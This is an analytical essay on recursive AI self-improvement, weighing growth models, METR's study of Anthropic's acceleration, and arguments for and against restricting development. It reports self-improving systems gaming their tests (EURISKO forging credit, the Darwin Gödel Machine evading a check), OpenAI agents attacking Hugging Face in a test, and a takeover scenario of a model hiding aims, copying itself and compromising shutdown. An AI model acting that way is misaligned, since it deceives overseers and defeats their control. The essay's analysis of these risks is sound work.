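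A whole laboratory of people, agents, automatic tests and chips can form a loop of recursive self-improvement, provided that each round's gains make the next round more productive. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop does not require a single program that rewrites itself. People could withdraw from the work one stage at a time, so there is no sharp boundary between research under human direction and a closed loop, and observers might disagree about when people had left. A growing share of work done by AI doesn't prove that a loop exists, because the work may not make later research any faster.

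### Proof and test scores

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, described a "seed AI" in 2001 whose improvements would make it better at improving itself, and that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later devised the Gödel machine. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change will help.

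Engineers can almost never prove that about real software. Today's systems instead try a change, test it and keep it if the score goes up. This is far more practical, but a system that improves itself this way is only as good as its tests, and it often learns to cheat. EURISKO, a program from 1981 that revised its own rules of thumb, learned to forge entries in the list that credited its rules with discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent agent that rewrites its own code, got round a check meant to catch it making things up. AIDE² produced speed gains that were not real, and Weco's hidden tests reduced the cheating without ending it.

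These cases partly explain why self-improvement has gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They are also a reason to doubt impressive scores from any system that helped improve itself.

### A simple model of the loop

Whether such a loop would produce ever-faster progress depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a standard way to model these effects for innovation in general.

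Let A stand for AI capability, and in particular for how much research AI can do. Let λ (lambda) be the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of discovery; if it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 41%. Let β (beta) measure how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage gain that a given amount of effort brings. Now suppose that AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A. Then:

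growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

Here θ (theta) is a constant that sets the starting pace. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ exceeds β by about 0.32, each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, so the second takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. If λ falls short of β by about 0.26, each later doubling takes a fifth longer than the one before, so the second takes 14.4 months and the third about 17.3. The table gives the total months needed to reach each level.

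| Doublings of A | Total gain | Each a fifth quicker | All equal | Each a fifth slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 21.6 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 29.3 | 36 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 32 times | 40.3 | 60 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 53.6 | 120 | 311.5 |

In the accelerating case, the infinitely many doublings take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. The formula therefore makes A infinite after five years, which is impossible, so it must stop holding before then. But by month 54 A has already grown a thousandfold, which most people would call an explosion even if progress stopped there. In the slowing case A also grows without limit, but a thousandfold gain takes about 26 years.

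The table also suggests why researchers struggle to settle this with data. After two doublings, a system heading for an explosion is less than five months ahead of one that is slowing down. Measurements of AI capability are rough enough that a year or two of them could easily fit either case.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend Jones's model step by step in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In the simple formula, this happens when λ is larger than β. They warn that these quantities may change, so a real acceleration could turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt".

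### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is computing hardware. It treats research as if it consisted only of thinking, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If half the time in a typical project were spent waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did all the other work instantly would only double the pace of research.

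Speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts the limit, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of this. Human code review became the bottleneck as its model Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Researchers disagree about how much hardware limits self-improvement. A shortage of chips would matter less if better researchers could learn as much from small experiments as worse ones do from large ones. Economists have tried to estimate how far skilled labour can replace the computing power used for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that AI will improve itself indefinitely. According to elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí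 misma?*, he told Live Science that a system can't keep improving unless it can also improve its own training, expand its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. His objection applies to a program confined to a computer, but less to a company that buys more chips every year.

Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Others help with only part of the job, and progress stalls once the other parts become the limit. AI might also get much better at tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, without improving as much at running a business or advising a patient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Campaigners who fear a sudden jump to superintelligence need to show that the gains would spread to other kinds of work.

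The simple model is too pessimistic about growth because it omits a feedback loop. Better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. This is already happening at individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop across the wider economy to work more slowly than software research.

### What AI does inside the laboratories

Public tests show that AI has become much better at some research tasks. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a known result is much easier than finding a new one. Anthropic also concedes that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. To estimate that, outsiders depend largely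 on figures the companies choose to publish.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its target of creating an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged its success by its own measurements. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

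According to the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a single agent running for 24 hours counts as three. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, but neither sum shows what the company got from that use.

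OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more useful. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but researchers had far more computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from AI.

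Another measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to a September 2026 Anthropic post on the pace of AI development. Claude works under human supervision even when it leads. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. Those models may well rate Claude too generously. Generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise, but the index can't show whether Claude leads the work that matters most.

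Anthropic was franker about another figure. It reported that its engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. A programmer with an AI assistant may write a lot of code that isn't needed.

Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The team then repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

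Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since July. Still, the result fits OpenAI's data. Agents can do most of the labour in a research project, but they are much less reliable at deciding which approach is worth pursuing and whether a finding means anything. Cunningham and colleagues mention this lack of "taste" as one reason a shortage of human researchers might limit the loop.

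In November, OpenAI raised its own rating for AI self-improvement. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, calls it the first model released outside the company to reach the "High" level, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as giving every researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and reserved the "Critical" level for fully automated research. High is therefore a serious milestone, but it falls short of AI that can do the research by itself.

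### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

Agents can do a lot of work without making AI improve any faster. Cunningham and colleagues used public data to try to estimate how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. By their rough estimate, each point has actually raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched.

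The estimate, published in September 2026, relies on unreliable reports of how much AI helps engineers, and its authors stress that it is uncertain. It suggests that the feedback had not yet crossed the threshold, but they think it has been getting stronger and could do so in the near future.

Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace. Its later estimates rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside study so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

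METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including results from unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the study.

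The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they call that figure very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI.

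The result depends heavily on the method, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The researchers suggest that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

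METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and people do seem to be poor judges of this. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. That is inconsistent with a company moving at twice its old speed, unless nearly all the time people save is lost to other bottlenecks. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

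METR's finding and the economists' "not yet" are compatible. METR measured progress at a company whose computing power was still growing, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped. A company can double its pace with help from AI and still need more chips every year to maintain that pace. However, the study suggests that the 9% estimate may already be out of date.

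Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and promised a company report on the subject within weeks. His reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company has rivals and an upcoming share sale.

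METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study and have little confidence in this conclusion. The interviews and data also indicate that people still direct the work and AI mostly assists them. However, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

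The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reported rising success on the tasks its researchers gave to agents, so the trend probably depends on which tasks one looks at. Naam also wrote before METR had published its figures for unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace, but that argument is much harder to sustain when internal models are included. The size of the effect also surprised some close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

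Some of the people building these systems share the campaigners' worry about speed. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper warning that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable within a few years, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. The forecasting draws partly on tentative extrapolations and is less impressive than the list of names. But the concern about automated research is hard to dismiss as uninformed when the chief scientist of a company that is automating it has signed the paper.

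### Which campaign statements hold up

The claim that AI companies are trying to build self-improving systems is correct, as the companies' own statements show. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that enables "iterative improvements" under human supervision, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace supports what the "misanthropic statement" implied about speed, but it can't show whether the company is deliberately racing or whether, as Tegmark alleges, it advertises self-improvement to investors.

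Yampolskiy's phrase "evolve their own code" literally describes the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude and ChatGPT do not rewrite themselves while people use them, so the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that they do. Companies use models to write much of the code used to build the next ones, but people still decide what goes into them.

Nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion has begun. The best evidence is that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, perhaps by a lot, but that the feedback was probably still too weak in September to sustain itself. Opponents of the campaign still have no good reason to call the loop science fiction, because the share of work that Claude leads, the pace of Anthropic's progress and the estimated strength of the feedback have all been rising. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning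 threshold for automated research by mid-July, although it agrees with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The Pro-Human declaration's proposed ban on systems that "autonomously self-improve" might well cover R-Zero and SEAL, which are small research projects, but probably not the work at Anthropic that METR studied, because people still direct it. Casar's phrase about AI developing new AI "instead of humans" would probably also exclude that work, since AI at Anthropic develops new AI alongside humans. METR estimates that this already accounts for most of a doubling in speed.

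## The argument that society is unprepared

When a company doubles the pace at which it improves its models, everyone else has half as long to get ready for each advance. Campaigners base their case for restriction on this mismatch. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI able to drive its own improvement may arrive within years.
2. Methods of controlling it, laws, emergency plans and support for workers take longer than that to build.
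3. Nobody could correct a failure with superintelligence afterwards.
4. If development slowed or stopped, people would use the extra time to prepare.

They conclude that governments should hold development back.

Campaigners rarely lay the argument out like this, and different groups rely on different parts of it. David Krueger of Evitable stresses that little time is left and that failure would be irreversible. When researchers asked him in January 2026 how people might build resilience to AI, Krueger (2026) objected that the question assumed people would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence "across the board in roughly five years" unless society changes course, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems because he believes other measures would leave the risk unacceptably high.

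Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI is more concerned with slow institutions. "In every major shift in history, society lagged behind innovation," he says in The Village Voice's *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, which carries the Alliance's byline. He gives the early internet and nuclear power as examples. He says AGI and superintelligence are possible "within the next decade or two", a looser forecast than Krueger's. He calls for safety research, openness from developers and legal safeguards.

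ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* adds that most politicians are neither aware of superintelligence nor planning for it. The group argues that because nobody can control such a system, whoever won the race to build it would lose control along with everyone else. PauseAI demands a halt until developers know how to make AI safe, and FLI sets conditions for lifting its prohibition. Both positions imply a hope that people would use a delay well.

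Some people accept much of this without wanting a ban. Jerome Glenn, a futurist who chairs the AGI panel of the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, wants national licensing and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet (Glenn, 2026). He argues that reliable human oversight may be impossible to restore afterwards.

### A century in a decade

The fullest version of the argument comes from Forethought, a research group that is not part of the campaign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) begins by comparing human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, with AI research effort, which could grow much faster. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about 10-fold each year, while the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold every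 year.

This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it would account for most of the growth in total research effort. Forethought estimates that making a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 1,000-fold. It allows a further factor of ten for clinical trials, laboratory equipment and other things that thinking can't speed up, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up improvements to its own software, but research effort still grows fivefold each year. Over ten years that is 5^10, or almost ten million, about a thousand times more than needed. Forethought therefore considers a century's progress in a decade more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, which it expects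 within two decades.

The margin looks enormous, but much of it could disappear if physical experiments slow research more than the allowance assumes. Forethought replies that progress could be concentrated in fields such as mathematics and computer science, which need few physical experiments. That would still be a great deal of change, but inventions would probably not be spread as evenly across fields as "a century of progress" suggests.

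To show what such speed would do to institutions, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so the effect can also be pictured as a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

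*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to doubt that only alignment needs solving in advance. The case for that view is that if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can deal with the rest. But a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize power before any better system existed to prevent it. Treaties also take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers are. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

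Forethought favours slowing an intelligence explosion, and one way it suggests doing this is to start the explosion earlier. If developers find the easier software improvements now, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once, so the explosion's top speed will be lower. Someone who accepts that society is unprepared could therefore want AI research to speed up today, which is the opposite of what PauseAI wants.

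### How soon

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), who is among those forecasting fast progress, wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that people might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. He put the chance of a successor built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026).

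The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong records of prediction, found much longer timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, although combining medians in this way is rough. The institute also set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. As of July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus, who were answering questions with lower standards, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

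Clark and the experts were forecasting different things. To start a loop of self-improvement, AI has to be good at only one occupation, AI research. But that difference can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. If AI took over AI research in 2028 and kept getting faster at it, it would presumably master the other occupations long before 2050. The median expert must therefore expect AI to take over AI research later than Clark does, or expect the loop to be weak.

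Neither forecast deserves much trust. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark knows his company's unpublished results but also has a stake in the company's importance. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known reply to forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, it argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are little more than personal judgement, because there is no set of similar past events to base them on.

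The most quoted measurement is METR's "time horizon". It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Between those releases it doubled about every four and a half months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, but Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both put the recent doubling time at about four months.

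A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of that length in spring 2028 at the slower rate and spring 2027 at the faster one.

There are several reasons not to treat this as a forecast of when research will be automated. The tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals, someone still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time, and METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that the easier a skill is to test, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that was very weak evidence of whether it could practise law.

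Campaigners claim only that self-improving AI may come within years, and the evidence supports this. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance by 2030 would have good reason to prepare, just as people insure their houses against much less likely fires. It is harder to say whether the same chance would justify a ban, because a ban would mean giving up far more than preparation would. If the experts' median is right, governments will have time to pass several rounds of legislation, and the argument will lose most of its urgency.

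### Laws and doubling times

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, about 63 months later. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every seven months, it doubles nine times in that period and grows 512-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles about 16 times and grows some 65,000-fold. If models could do one-minute tasks at the start, by the end they could do tasks that take a person eight and a half hours on the slower trend, or half a year of full-time work on the faster one.

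This illustrates how much can change while legislators work on one law, but it does not measure how unprepared anyone is. A duty to test a model and report accidents applies equally well whether the model can work for a minute or a month. The choice of dates also makes the EU look slower than it was. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Companies had to start complying with those rules in August 2025, a year before enforcement began.

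Governments can also move much faster in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. But civil servants had already drafted much of it for an influenza pandemic, and everyone could see the emergency. A government facing an intelligence explosion might not have a law already drafted, and the crisis might not be obvious.

The other preparations take very different amounts of time. Officials could write an emergency plan for rogue AI in months, though they would need longer to rehearse it. Support for workers would probably require legislation, but it is needed only as fast as employers replace people, which may be slowly. Control methods are the hardest to plan for because they depend on discoveries, which legislation cannot guarantee. Steinhauser says that the AI companies are "not even close" to solving alignment. If he is right, nobody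 knows whether the work will take five years or fifty, and the premise that preparation is slow is much stronger for alignment than for laws.

### Whether people could undo a failure

Krueger thinks people could lose control of AI either quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually. Only the quick version fits the premise that nobody could correct a failure.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the sudden case as one in which an AI system behaves well during training while hiding other aims. By the time anyone discovers those aims, the system has copied itself widely and compromised the mechanisms meant to shut it down. Such a failure would be impossible to correct almost by definition, so the disagreement is over whether any system could reach that point.

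Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this argument. They say organisations give AI important decisions only after it has handled smaller ones well. A robot that ignored traffic laws because it had been told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be withdrawn long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good reply when the AI's faults are easy to see, but it is weaker against AI that behaves well only when tested. They call that "a mere engineering problem" and point out that investigators can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect the deception. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid route to superintelligence, disputes the claim that people can stay safe by controlling AI they have not managed to align.

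In the gradual case, people hand over decisions one at a time because AI makes them more cheaply and their competitors are doing the same. Each step is reversible at first. A bank that regrets automating its loan decisions can rehire its loan officers. Twenty years later, the loan officers have retired, every rival has automated, and going back might bankrupt the bank. Reversal would then be very hard, as it is for cities built around cars, but "could not be corrected" is too strong, since people would have had years of warning and many chances to act.

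These two dangers call for different policies. The risk of a sudden takeover is a reason to ban dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Gradual loss of control does not require superintelligence, so AI just below the legal limit could still take over most of the work of banks, courts and ministries. Rules about which decisions people must keep would address that danger more directly. Campaigners who mention both dangers but ask only for a ban on superintelligence address only the risk of a sudden takeover.

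Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the uncertainty with more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to argue against drastic policies. But campaigners can use it too, because if research can establish whether superintelligence is dangerous, it seems sensible to finish the research first.

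### Ten years in which nobody prepares

Suppose every government bans the development of more powerful AI from January 2027 to January 2037, and everyone obeys, but nobody spends more on preparation than they do today. Safety researchers keep their present budgets, legislatures pass no new AI laws, and no ministry rehearses for an emergency.

The world would still gain something. At today's rate, ten years would produce five times as much safety research as two, although researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than those of 2026. Workers and schools would have more time to adapt to existing AI. If superintelligence turned out to be fatal, everyone would have lived another ten years.

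A ten-year ban would also take away the chance to learn from a series of smaller advances. Chips would keep improving for other purposes. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, a company could begin in 2037 with a training run 16 times as large as before the ban for the same money. With ten years of untried ideas from AI researchers as well, the first new model might be a huge leap, and legislators would face it with laws written for the AI of 2026.

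A temporary halt is therefore worth much less if nobody prepares for the restart, and could even do harm. Groups that want a permanent ban, such as ControlAI, do not have this problem, because development would not restart.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why restrictions on chips can only delay the spread of AI capabilities. Better hardware and methods gradually make any given capability affordable to more people, so society will need to use the delay to prepare, though it may not.

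In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that government investment in resilience has been "underwhelming". They had yet to see the US federal government take concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. An opponent of a pause could conclude that governments which did little while AI was advancing quickly would do even less once a ban had removed the time pressure.

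Campaigners can reply that the right kind of ban would give companies a reason to pay for safety research. Under FLI's conditions, companies hoping to build superintelligence would first have to win over scientists and the public. Drug companies similarly fund clinical trials because they need approval to sell their drugs. This is a good answer for alignment, but it is less convincing for emergency plans and support for workers, which FLI's conditions do not mention, although the public might refuse its consent without them.

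### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that society has much more time than campaigners believe. They argue that a new AI method has no large effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage can only happen so fast, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because the gains came only after factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had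 already prescribed antibiotics.

They find the same pattern with chatbots. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides, Narayanan writes of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

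These adoption figures are old by AI standards, and newer ones are hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that people have taken up AI unusually quickly, but that there is still no clear effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean adoption really is slow, or that firms are still reorganising and the gains will come later. The review also describes the view that very capable AI would get around the usual obstacles by learning each organisation's habits on the job.

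Campaigners' best answer is that slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers no protection if AI first becomes dangerous inside the company that builds it. AI developers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, and the self-improvement loop would run on their own computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their May 2026 essay, they say that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption, so their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because in their view the important obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design can't remove them. But in a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is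 more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan repeated the caveat in a July 2026 keynote. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the framework correct "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

The leading alternative to the campaigners' view therefore makes an exception for AI self-improvement, the event that worries them most. The exception does not make self-improvement likely, but it means that slow adoption alone cannot settle the argument, which still depends on how soon AI can improve itself and how strong the feedback loop is.

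### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could protect whistleblowers and pay security experts to find flaws in hospital and school computers. All of these measures would help however AI develops, and many would also help against dangers unrelated to AI.

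In their view, prohibition depends too much on a single defence. They believe rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions would provide a few months' delay at most unless governments also controlled which models anyone could publish. If a leak or a cheaper training method then got around the restrictions, society would have few other defences. They compare AI with the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Programmers dealt with this by patching software and paying people to report flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

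The journalist Derek Thompson admires the original essay but asks what happens if it is wrong and AI is heading for superintelligence. Krueger says more bluntly that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Better-defended hospitals would help against criminals using AI, but it is much less clear whether they would help against a system that could outwit their defenders.

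Most resilience measures are compatible with a ban, and a delay would give governments time to carry them out. A few conflict with a ban, such as the open models and greater competition that Narayanan and Kapoor favour so that defenders everywhere have good tools. A government can't spread powerful AI widely while restricting it to a few supervised laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach could make a superintelligence harder to control.

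There is more agreement on self-improvement. In November 2025, the pair and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor 2025). According to a published abstract, they agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that governments should prevent *unmonitored* recursive self-improvement. This last condition is much weaker than what campaigners want, because a company could meet it by letting inspectors watch. But it is still a limit on self-improvement itself, and two of the campaign's most prominent critics support it.

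### Learning by using

Another objection to delay is that societies learn to manage a technology only by using it. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. In the early decades of the car, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. Many experts expected AI-generated fake videos to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say did not happen. Chatbots that encourage their users' delusions, however, surprised most observers.

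If people predict this badly, early laws may address the wrong dangers. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case matters most for legal scholars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. Ten years of preparing for superintelligence might likewise produce detailed plans for a machine that nobody builds. Delay also holds back benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine, so a ban could prevent both.

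Campaigners reply that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. "You don't build an airplane without a landing system," Steinhauser says. Early aviators learned a great deal from crashes, but a crash killed a few people and left everyone else to study the wreckage. The strength of the campaigners' objection therefore depends on whether a failure with superintelligence would be irreversible. Learning by use is probably the best method available for gradual harms, such as bad automated decisions about loans, but it would be useless against a sudden takeover.

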